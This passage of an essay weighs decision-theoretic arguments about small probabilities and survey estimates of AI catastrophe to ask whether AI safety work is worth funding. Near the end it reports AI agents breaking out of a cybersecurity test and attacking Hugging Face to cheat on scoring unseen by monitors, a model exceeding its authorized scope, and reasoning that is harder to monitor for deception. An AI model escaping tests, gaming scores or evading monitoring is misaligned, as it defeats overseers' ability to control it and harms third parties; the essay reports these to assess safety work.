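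Tail discounting also gives a very different answer from the simple rule about one team's contribution. Suppose a team raises humanity's chance of survival from 20% to 20.001%, an increase of 1 in 100,000. Someone who applies the simple rule to the event "this team makes the difference" gives the team no credit. Someone who uses tail discounting looks at how the whole world might turn out, and gives the team credit because survival is far from the cutoff with or without the team.

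If the cutoff is ε, the chance of survival is p and survival is worth V more than catastrophe, trimming both ends leaves an expected value of

(p − ε)V ÷ (1 − 2ε).

Raising p by a small amount d therefore adds dV ÷ (1 − 2ε), slightly more than the ordinary expected value of the gain, as long as p stays between ε and 1 − ε. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, even Yudkowsky's estimate of a 0.5% chance of survival is high enough for small improvements to count in full.

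Tail discounting can do more damage to arguments that count future people. A cutoff of 1 in 1,000 would remove Greaves and MacAskill's 0.01% chance that humanity fills the Milky Way, but leave their more modest estimates in place. According to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen accepts that discounting protects people from Pascal's mugging, but thinks the case for giving priority to the far future survives discounting.

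### A thousand teams

Now suppose 1,000 teams each have a separate 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 1%.

If 8 billion lives are at stake, the teams together save about 80 million in expectation. But each team's own chance of success is below 1 in 10,000, so if each team ignores chances that small, they should all stop work.

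Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson object to cutoffs partly for this kind of reason in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). Regulators call a risk "de minimis" when it is too small to bother with. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that people who use a cutoff will either ignore things that plainly matter, even the certain death of a person, or need more information than ordinary people have. If a chemical will kill exactly one of a city's million residents, and nobody knows which, an official who considers the residents one at a time finds only one-in-a-million risks and ignores them all. The official could add up the risks first, but would then have to find and estimate every small risk before ignoring any of them, which is the work a cutoff was supposed to avoid.

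Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people, facing a long series of choices, would prefer to maximize expected value in each one. This is a good reason to count small chances that come up often. It is a weaker reason for someone making a single decision about whether to spend a career on work that will probably fail.

The obvious remedy is to apply the cutoff to all the teams together, but someone then has to decide which efforts belong together, as with Yudkowsky's "whole routes". Tail discounting avoids this problem when humanity has a fair chance of survival anyway, because each team's contribution then counts. But if humanity would certainly die out without the teams, the first ten together only raise the chance of survival to about 1 in 10,000, and their work counts for almost nothing, although the eleventh team's does count.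 No team will start if each waits until its own work would count.

### The devil's tickets

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every possible rule for handling small probabilities has a serious fault, including any rule that refuses absurd gambles. They begin with a story. You are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, and you accept. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and keeps making offers, each multiplying the years by ten and cutting the probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

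Each exchange seemed like a bargain, yet together they turned a certain year of life into almost certain death. The general argument is as follows:

1. You can have some good thing for certain.
2. For any prize and any chance of getting it, some larger prize would make up for a slightly smaller chance.
3. So you can make a series of exchanges, each an improvement on the last, until your chance is as small as anyone likes.
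4. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
5. So, however small the chance, some prize makes it better than the good thing you could have had for certain.

Beckstead and Thomas call accepting the conclusion *recklessness*, which is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism. A person who rejects step 2 is *timid*, and thinks that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. A person who rejects step 4 gives up *transitivity*, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set that option aside.

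Small-probability discounting is one form of timidity. Another is to say that value has an upper limit, so that at some point a bigger prize is hardly any better. Timidity has odd results even when no chance is tiny. Suppose someone won't give up a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people for a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The 10% chance comes from a raffle, in which a winning ticket starts a machine that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers a new machine that saves 10,000, but has a 1% risk of a fault that would reduce this to 999. That seems a clear improvement. The next model, with the same risk, saves 100,000, or 998 if it has a fault. After 1,000 such improvements, the machine saves 10^1,003 people if it works and nobody if it doesn't. The raffle now gives a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number, which the timid person had turned down in favour of the original 10% chance of saving 1,000.

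An upper limit on value also makes the value of good deeds depend on faraway events. If happy civilizations in other galaxies had already brought total value close to the limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have almost no value.

Recklessness is no easier to accept. In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Suppose the gamble saves 2 people if heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one life to the expected number saved (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, ⅛ × 8), so that number is infinite. A reckless person values a ticket for this gamble above anything it can pay out, so they would trade any result, however good, for a new ticket. Given some mild assumptions, they must also prefer any chance of an infinite good to any certain finite good, as in Pascal's original wager.

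Tarsney (2023) likewise argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can satisfy all the intuitions against long shots. A person can still satisfy some of them, and prefer one set of odd consequences to another.

### An argument from the Indus Valley

Wilkinson prefers fanaticism. The argument he finds most convincing concerns the ancient Indus Valley civilization, about which archaeologists know little. He begins by supposing that fanaticism is false and that, for example, a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large (Risky), is no better than saving one person for certain (Safe).

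1. What matters is how well the whole history of the world goes, including parts that nobody can change. One of these is how good life was in the Indus Valley. Call its value B, measured in lives.
2. The choice is therefore between Safe + B and Risky + B.
3. Suppose a person's uncertainty about B follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-like curve with very thick tails, and half the probability lies within a million lives of the midpoint. For any total value, compare the chances of reaching it. Safe helps only if B alone would fall short by no more than one life. Risky helps whenever B alone would fall short and the gamble pays off. At the midpoint, Safe adds about 0.32 in a million to the chance and Risky adds about 0.5 in a million. If the prize is large enough, Risky is also ahead at every other total.
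4. An option with a better chance of reaching every total is better. (This principle is called stochastic dominance.) So Risky + B is better than Safe + B.
5. Now suppose archaeologists work out exactly what B was. Adding the same known amount to both options shouldn't change which is better, so Risky turns out to be no better than Safe, whatever they find.
6. A person who rejects fanaticism must therefore judge Risky + B better today while knowing that any discovery about B would make them withdraw the judgment.

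Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism. It is certainly awkward, and the principles in steps 4 and 5 are hard to give up.

The best reply is to show that fanatics have the same problem. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, identifies the principle behind step 6, which is that if A would be no better than B whatever you learned about some question, then A is no better than B now. A fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance has to break this principle too. If X and Y are separate St Petersburg gambles, and each of Y's prizes is slightly larger, then Y is better than X by stochastic dominance. But any prize Y yields will be finite, and once a fanatic learns what it is, they would rather have the unplayed gamble X. So the fanatic has to say that Y is better than X now, even though it would be no better whatever they learned about Y's result.

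The premises of Wilkinson's argument therefore can't all be true. A fanatic might limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but B in Wilkinson's argument has infinitely many possible values. Russell shows that other restrictions can revive the case for fanaticism if one strengthens the remaining assumptions. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he thinks every consistent view that remains is very strange.

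### Far-fetched or merely unlikely

We may be able to refuse a mugger without settling any of this. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two offers. In one, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to use magic to save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In the other, a warlord asks for your change and promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Even if the two offers have the same expected value, most people would refuse the man and pay the warlord. A rule that ignores chances below some cutoff can't explain this difference when both chances are equally small.

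Kaczmarek suggests that people may ignore outlandish outcomes, which could happen only if the world worked in a way they scarcely believe in. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits what we know about the weather, whereas the magician's success would overturn our whole understanding of the world. Low probability still matters, because people can be seriously torn between theories that make each other look absurd. If two theories of gravity are equally credible, and a device in your garage would destroy the world if one of them is correct, you shouldn't switch it on just because the other theory makes the danger look ridiculous.

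On this view, someone who takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously can't ignore safety work, because one researcher's chance of making the difference is small for ordinary reasons, such as the difficulty of the problem and the number of other people involved. Someone who thinks superhuman AI is fantasy may ignore safety work, but has to defend that belief against the evidence. In this respect, Kaczmarek's distinction is close to Karnofsky's demand for evidence. It also seems to match what people dislike about muggings better than any cutoff does.

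### Wanting to make a difference

Some people avoid long shots because they don't want to find out that their work achieved nothing. They can do this without ignoring every chance below some cutoff. A donor might prefer saving one person for certain to a 1% chance of saving 200 because the gamble will probably save nobody, even though it saves two people in expectation.

Such a donor is averse to risk about the *difference they make*. Aversion to risk about how the world turns out is different, and usually favors work against extinction. People pay more than their expected loss to insure a house because losing it would be so bad, and someone who felt that way about the world would pay extra to protect it.

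Hilary Greaves, Teruji Thomas, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill criticize the donor's attitude in *On the desire to make a difference*. They argue that benevolence is a desire for the world to go better, and that people who avoid risk to their own contribution may choose a worse prospect for the world. For example, suppose a coin toss will decide how many people a rescue service saves. You can either add one person to each result, or swap the results for heads and tails and add two people to each. Swapping gives the world a better prospect, but someone avoiding risk may add one because swapping could save fewer people than doing nothing.

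| | Heads | Tails | Your difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 saved | 0 saved | none |
| Add one person | 101 saved | 1 saved | +1 for certain |
| Reverse the results and add two | 2 saved | 102 saved | −98 or +102 |

Saving one extra person whatever happens gives an even chance of saving 1 or 101 people in total. Reversing the results gives an even chance of saving 2 or 102, which is plainly better. But somebody who hates risk in how much difference they personally make will choose to save the one extra person, because reversing the results has a 50% chance of making them responsible for 98 fewer people being saved.

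The same attitude can also defeat a group's shared purpose. If 10,000 donors each save one person for certain, they save 10,000 people. If each instead takes a separate 1% chance of saving 200, they will almost certainly save between 15,000 and 25,000. Choosing the certain option makes each donor surer of having saved someone, but if they all choose it, thousands more people die. Beckstead and Thomas think the objections to judging options by the difference one makes oneself extend to all timid views.

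A person may reasonably want their working life to have mattered, but that wish is about their own life and is a poor reason for a foundation or a government to turn down a project.

### At the odds people claim for AI safety

Someone who rejects fanaticism has to accept only that *some* chance is too small to be worth taking, however large the prize. They need not think that 1 in 17,000, one team member's share in Wiblin's 2015 example, is too small. They could accept the first 9,700 or so of the devil's exchanges, which would leave them with a ticket that has about that chance of working, and refuse the remaining 40,000. They would be timid in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, but could still work on AI safety for the sake of the 8 billion people now alive.

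The St Petersburg gamble, the chance of infinite goods and most of the dispute over the Indus Valley therefore matter little at the odds that defenders of safety work usually claim, though they do matter at Bostrom's billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, and for anyone who would continue the work however small its chance of success became. Wilkinson also reports an argument by Tarsney that would justify acting on chances much smaller than 1 in 17,000. Tarsney thinks our uncertainty about life on distant planets has roughly the shape that B needed. If so, stochastic dominance alone favors many gambles with chances of one in a billion or better, even for people who reject fanaticism. But the argument depends on a speculative estimate of the number of inhabited planets.

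The problems with cutoffs do arise at the odds people claim for AI safety. On Wiblin's figures, the team of five has a 1-in-3,300 chance and each member has a 1-in-17,000 chance, so Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000 would count the team's chance but ignore each member's. It would also exclude Greaves and MacAskill's whole $1 billion program, which has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, unless one counted the program as part of a larger effort or used tail discounting. The wish to make a difference matters here too, because any one team member will almost certainly not be the reason humanity survives.

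None of these rules excludes the field as a whole if it has the 3% chance of success that Wiblin's numbers imply. To dismiss the field as a long shot, a critic has to show that this figure is far too high.

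## What the chances of success are

Few of the published numbers about AI risk help to decide whether that 3% is too high. Researchers and forecasters have often estimated the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, but they have rarely estimated the chance that safety work will succeed, and even more rarely how much difference added effort would make.

An estimate of catastrophe depends on its author's view of safety work but doesn't reveal it. Suppose AI would cause a catastrophe with probability D if all safety work failed, and that the work succeeds with probability S. The catastrophe probability is then

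D × (1 − S).

Three people could arrive at 10% in very different ways:

| Danger if safety work fails (D) | Success probability (S) | Catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |

The person in the top row thinks AI is deadly by default and that researchers will almost certainly deal with the danger. The person in the bottom row thinks AI is probably harmless and safety research is useless. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* similarly argued that some forecasters may give low probabilities of doom because they expect governments to intervene, so it is a mistake to cite those numbers as a reason for governments not to intervene.

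### What AI researchers think about catastrophe

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and published its fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied. After removing replies from people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 responses, all from December 2024.

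Respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as worded in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). A year earlier the median was 5%, in a round with 2,778 participants that AI Impacts described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The doubling may exaggerate the change in opinion, because people favor round numbers and a modest change can move the median straight from 5% to 10%.

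The median of 10% also doesn't show how much the researchers disagree. Hanania reports that a quarter of them put the danger at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 25% or more, and concludes that the field "can't agree on anything".

AI Impacts varies the wording of its question to see whether it affects the answers. According to its *FAQ*, it randomly assigns respondents to one of three versions, one of which covers only the next hundred years. In 2023 every version had a median of 5% or 10%, which suggests the wording made little difference. It matters much more on other subjects. In the latest round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2098. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the 56-year gap.

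People often cite the 10% in public debate without its conditions. Aaron Scher of MIRI, in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), described it as roughly the chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". But the question also covers futures in which people survive without power, and it doesn't ask respondents to assume that development continues unchecked. Extinction is also harder to bring about than collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are widely dispersed and depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees, so an AI that wrecked the world's institutions would still need another way to kill the survivors. A calculation that multiplies a probability by 8 billion lives should therefore leave out futures in which those people survive without power.

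Smaller polls show the same spread. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI is to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a university in Gothenburg, put the chance at 60% to 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group thought nobody knew enough to give a number.

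*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports the answers of 241 language models to the AI Impacts survey question. Their median answer was 10%. This adds very little to the surveys, since the models were presumably trained on texts that quote them.

### What forecasters think

AI researchers are not necessarily good forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute also consults superforecasters, people who have done unusually well at predicting world events. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the skeptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

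The institute's standing panel, LEAP, is much larger. Its *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked the panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The experts gave separate answers for slow progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

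| Median expert's chance of catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe of this kind could leave 90% of humanity alive and in charge, and a bloodless AI takeover wouldn't count as one. So the 10% in the last column and the 10% from AI Impacts refer to different things.

### Named estimates from 2025 and 2026

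In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, responded by estimating a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes him calling that "ridiculously high".

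Others have given much higher estimates. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date attached. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Yudkowsky's 99.5% is the highest estimate. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks fears of a takeover are overblown, though TVW quotes no figure from him.

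These numbers aren't directly comparable, because Irving's has no deadline and Williams's applies only if governments and companies do nothing. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as saying that 10% within a decade seems "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

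Some of the most alarming statements contain no number. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. By November he spoke of a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him, calls such an early date an outlier, even among people who fear extinction. A "reasonable chance" could mean 2% or 30%, which would have very different implications for policy.

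### Estimates of success

All of these figures are about catastrophe. There are few estimates of the chance of success beyond individual judgments, such as Wiblin's illustrative 30% for solving the safety problem, Karnofsky's better than 10% for avoiding a takeover even if the field grows little, and MIRI's view that success is "very unlikely".

Surveys seldom ask safety researchers whether anyone will solve alignment in time. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reports answers to a related question. Bensinger wrote to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 answered. One of his two questions was about the existential risk from "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". Respondents had reason to give a high number only if they thought more research would make the difference. They could give a low number either because they thought the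 problem was easy enough for current efforts to solve or because they thought it was too hard for any amount of research.

In the latest AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more or much more safety research. This suggests that most of them think it does some good, but they could want more of it without expecting it to succeed.

LEAP has a forecast for one step that supporters of regulation might count as progress, though it would be far less than preventing a catastrophe. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 25% chance by 2028. Two days after the panel closed, the American government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute didn't count this, because the models had already been released.

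### Estimates of what effort changes

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from 37 countries estimated the harm that various AI risks might do over five years under two scenarios. In one, governments and organizations make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The difference between an expert's two answers is an estimate of how much those efforts would reduce the harm. This is the right sort of comparison, although it covers the whole world's efforts and most of the harms fall far short of extinction.

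The press has mostly repeated the study's catastrophe figures, and not very clearly. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* gives a 10% chance of catastrophic harm (over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years unless people add safeguards. But NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives 21.5% for harm from AI's dangerous capabilities alone. The chance of any kind of catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of one particular kind, so the 10% must be an average or measure something else.

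The LEAP forecasts allow a rough calculation about slowing AI down. The median chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow. Suppose a campaign moves one percentage point of probability from the rapid scenario to the slow one:

1. The chance of catastrophe falls by 1% × 8% = 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250.
2. The catastrophe would kill at least 10% of 8 billion people, or 800 million.
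3. The campaign saves at least 640,000 lives in expectation.

The Forecasting Research Institute did not make this calculation, and it is weak evidence. Medians can't be reliably combined this way. The experts may also have assumed that progress would be slow because AI proved hard to build. That world could be safer than one where governments hold back an AI that companies know how to build. The calculation also assumes that the campaign moves the odds by a whole percentage point, but nobody has measured how much it moves them.

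SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Nanda, in interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research, said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risks. He evidently thinks his work helps, but he gave no estimate of how much.

### Technical evidence from 2026

Direct estimates are scarce, so the next best evidence is whether the work has made progress. In August 2026 Anthropic reported a study in which automated researchers (AI systems doing the research) mitigated ten target alignment failures. This is encouraging for Karnofsky's hopeful scenario, where fairly safe AI systems help make more capable ones safe. But mitigating a failure doesn't necessarily eliminate it. The study is also weaker evidence about faults that no one has noticed, or that a more capable system would hide,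 because someone has to know about a failure before making it a target.

This limitation became more worrying in September, when OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship model, was harder to monitor. Researchers often look for deception by reading the steps a model writes out as it works toward an answer. If those steps become less informative, an apparent fix is harder to check. OpenAI still considers Astra safer than its earlier models, according to an analyst quoted in Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Both claims can be true, because a model might misbehave less often while giving fewer clues when it does.

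OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. One can read this as a success, because the company found the fault and held the model back. It also means that one of the world's best-funded developers could not fix the fault in time for the launch.

Testing had gone worse in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. SMARTmania reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored and cheat on it. The OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know it was happening, which is a poor result for a field that hopes to catch misbehavior through monitoring.

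There may also be less time than people assumed. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a report by four of its researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones quotes one skeptic who thought the report was "missing too much". If METR is right, automated alignment research will have to keep pace with every other kind of automated research.

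### Policy evidence from 2026

Political support for slowing AI down grew in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated research could push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower development and independent evaluation of models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

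The signatories' request was more modest than the warning. They wanted the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development, which they acknowledged don't exist yet. They were not asking anyone to slow down now. Their reason was that competition makes it very hard for any company or country to slow down alone. Irving, who had left the industry's leading companies, thought companies exaggerated how much of the problem was coordination and could simply stop.

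The agreements governments and companies have made so far are weak. Six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors at the end of September, but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. President Trump has also preferred to let developers volunteer new models for examination by intelligence agencies before release, rather than mandate testing across the industry.

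Since then, evaluators have gained more access but no right to it. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. As Mother Jones notes, this still depends on company policy, and critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

This is more encouraging evidence about the chance of an effective treaty than there was in 2025, when no such letter or accord existed. But it shows that people in the industry want the option of slowing down, which they can want without giving anything up. No company or government has yet had to show that it would accept the losses that come with using that option.

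### Why the numbers are fragile

"Success" might mean that humanity survives, that it also keeps control of its future, or that a particular project works. Wiblin counted a better-aligned AI as a success, while Karnofsky's standard was avoiding a takeover. A technique could make an AI better aligned, and humanity could still lose control ten years later. Two people who put the chance of success at 30% and 3% may therefore be estimating the chances of different outcomes.

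Many estimates also come from multiplying several guesses, as Wiblin did with three. If each of the three is 2.15 times too high, the result is about ten times too high. Independent errors partly cancel, so three guesses that are each typically off by a factor of 2 give a product typically off by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3). But the same person usually makes all the guesses, and an optimist is likely to be optimistic in every one.

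Who answers matters at least as much. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less at the venues it draws on. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't a representative sample. Safety teams are overrepresented. Most people who work on AI safety chose to because they thought the danger was serious, so their estimates of the chance of catastrophe will tend to be high. They may also overestimate the chance of success, since fewer people take up work they think is hopeless. The field is small enough for opinions to spread quickly, so agreement within it is weaker evidence than agreement among people who formed their views independently.

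Surveys of what worries people can give a different impression from surveys of probability. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio mentions, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with a median of 10%, because people can take a risk seriously and still worry more about something else. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews. In that poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that self-improving AI could be a major risk to humanity within five years and 7.8% found it not at all plausible, but these answers can't be used in an expected value calculation because they aren't probabilities.

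Weather forecasters can check whether their 10% forecasts are accurate because they make thousands of forecasts and see what happens. Nobody will ever be able to check forecasts of human extinction this way. If humanity is still here in 2100, that won't refute someone who gave it a 10% or even a 50% chance of dying out by then. LEAP includes questions that will have answers within a few years, and these may show whose judgment to trust about the pace of AI. They will be less useful for judging whether safety work prevents a catastrophe, since that depends on what would have happened without it.

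### If the estimates are wrong by a factor of ten

An error of a factor of ten would not be surprising, since the two groups in the adversarial collaboration differed by a factor of more than 160. The next table uses figures from earlier arguments, on the assumption that the work is a tenth as effective as claimed. The 60% in the top row is only an example of a chance that most people would call likely.

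| Position | Claimed figure | A tenth as effective | Does the case survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success must be likely | 60% | 6% | No |
| The field needs better than a 1% chance | 3% | 0.3% | No |
| A long project needs at least 1 in 2,000 | 3% | 0.3% | Yes |
| Shulman and Thornley's cautious case for their $400 billion package | 0.1 points | 0.01 points | No, it needs about 0.06 |
| $1 billion of safety work, counting people now alive, at $7 million a life | $12,500 a life | $125,000 a life | Yes |
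| The same, counting 10^14 future people, against bednets at $4,000 a life | $1 a life | $10 a life | Yes |
| Gowers's case for mathematicians | 8 million lives | 800,000 lives | Yes |

The demand that success be likely is the position most vulnerable to errors in the estimate, and the work might not meet it even if the estimate is far too low. If the field's chance is really 30% instead of 3%, most people still wouldn't call that likely. A lower threshold is safer only because it leaves more room for error between the estimate and the threshold. If the estimated benefits are ten times too high, Shulman and Thornley's package fails on their cautious assumptions. On their more generous ones, where the estimated benefits are over 20 times the cost, it would still return more than twice what it costs.

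The strong form of the fallback argument passes easily, and would do so even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred. That insensitivity also leaves it open to Yudkowsky's 2013 complaint about people who stop responding to evidence. The modest form is easier to test. At $125,000 per life saved, the work is still good value by the standards of American safety regulation, but it costs about 31 times as much per life as bednets, up from about three times as much.

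The case for pursuing any gain in the odds also holds if the gain is ten times smaller than estimated, as long as it is real. A much smaller error could defeat that case if it meant the work was doing harm instead of helping.

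## How the odds should direct effort

Someone who thinks safety work is worth doing still has to decide how much to do and which kind. A foundation with a million dollars to give away can make a mistake by looking first at the project most likely to succeed, because a project that will probably succeed anyway may have little use for the money.

### Three ratios

Many people in effective altruism compare causes using a framework that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) devised. It asks how important a problem is, how tractable it is and how neglected it is. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from an organization that advises people on their careers, turns each question into a ratio:

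- *Importance* is the good done for each percent of the problem solved.
- *Tractability* is the percent of the problem solved for each percent increase in resources.
- *Neglectedness* is the percent increase in resources that one extra dollar or person brings.

Multiplied together, the percentages cancel:

(good ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ dollar) = good ÷ dollar.

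80,000 Hours counts a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as solving a tenth of it for certain. For an all-or-nothing problem, the share solved is therefore a probability. If P is the chance of success when a field has resources R, and success is worth V, the three factors are V, dP/d(ln R) and 1/R, and their product is

V × dP/dR.

The value of a marginal contribution does not depend on the success probability P, so a field with a 2% chance of success and one with a 60% chance have the same marginal value if an extra dollar raises both chances by the same amount.

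80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale where two points represent a factor of ten. Suppose that solving AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points (16 points for importance), that 1,000 people work on it (6 for neglectedness), and that doubling their number would solve 1% of the problem (4 for tractability). The scores total 26. Calculated directly, one more person would lower the risk by 10% × 1% ÷ 1,000, or 1 in a million, which agrees with 80,000 Hours' conversion table.

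Those inputs are only illustrative, and tractability is the hardest of the three to estimate. 80,000 Hours used to judge it qualitatively, then redefined it as the share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. This might be 10% to 100% for an easy problem and 1% for one where progress is slow. The estimate also depends on how broadly the problem is defined. Malaria scores better than global health as a whole, and a promising part of AI safety will score better than the entire field.

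*Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. It doesn't matter for some kinds of work, such as hauling away a pile of trash, where each extra dollar removes about as much as the last, however many others are already paying. Neglectedness is a good guide only if people fund the best opportunities first, so that later money achieves less.

### Two routes

Suppose a grant could raise the chance of success on route A from 2% to 2.5%, or on route B from 60% to 60.2%. A funder who supports only projects with at least a 10% chance of success will choose B. A funder who compares marginal contributions will choose A, because it gains 0.5 percentage points rather than 0.2. If the routes guard against separate disasters that would each kill a billion people, the grant would save 5 million lives in expectation on route A and 2 million on route B.

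The comparison changes if both routes are meant to prevent the same disaster. The table assumes that their successes are independent.

| How the routes combine | Gain from funding A | Gain from funding B |
|---|---|---|
| They prevent separate disasters of equal size | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| Either one is enough to prevent the same disaster | 0.2 points | 0.196 points |
| Preventing the disaster takes both | 0.3 points | 0.004 points |

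If either route alone is enough, A's extra half a percentage point matters only in the 40% of cases where B fails, and A's advantage nearly disappears. If humanity needs both, funding A is 75 times as valuable as funding B, because A is the less likely to succeed. A funder who required a minimum success probability would choose B in every case.

Safety projects are hard to evaluate one by one. Improving a technique for controlling AI is worth very little if the technique is useless without a treaty that nobody expects, or if another technique would have worked anyway. A funder therefore needs at least a rough idea of how a project fits with the others.

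### When a minimum is still useful

Real estimates are much less exact than 2.5% and 60.2%. On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, a difference of 4 points means a factor of 100. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident only when the difference is at least that large, and treats 3 points or less as a close call. A's advantage of two and a half times is 0.8 points, so by that standard nobody should be confident that A is better.

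Correcting for the optimizer's curse could also reverse the ranking. If A's estimate is so speculative that only a fifth of its claimed gain should count, while four-fifths of B's should, A's gain shrinks to 0.1 points and B's to 0.16. A funder who can't make this correction properly might use a minimum success probability as a crude substitute, since people often know least about the work that is least likely to succeed.

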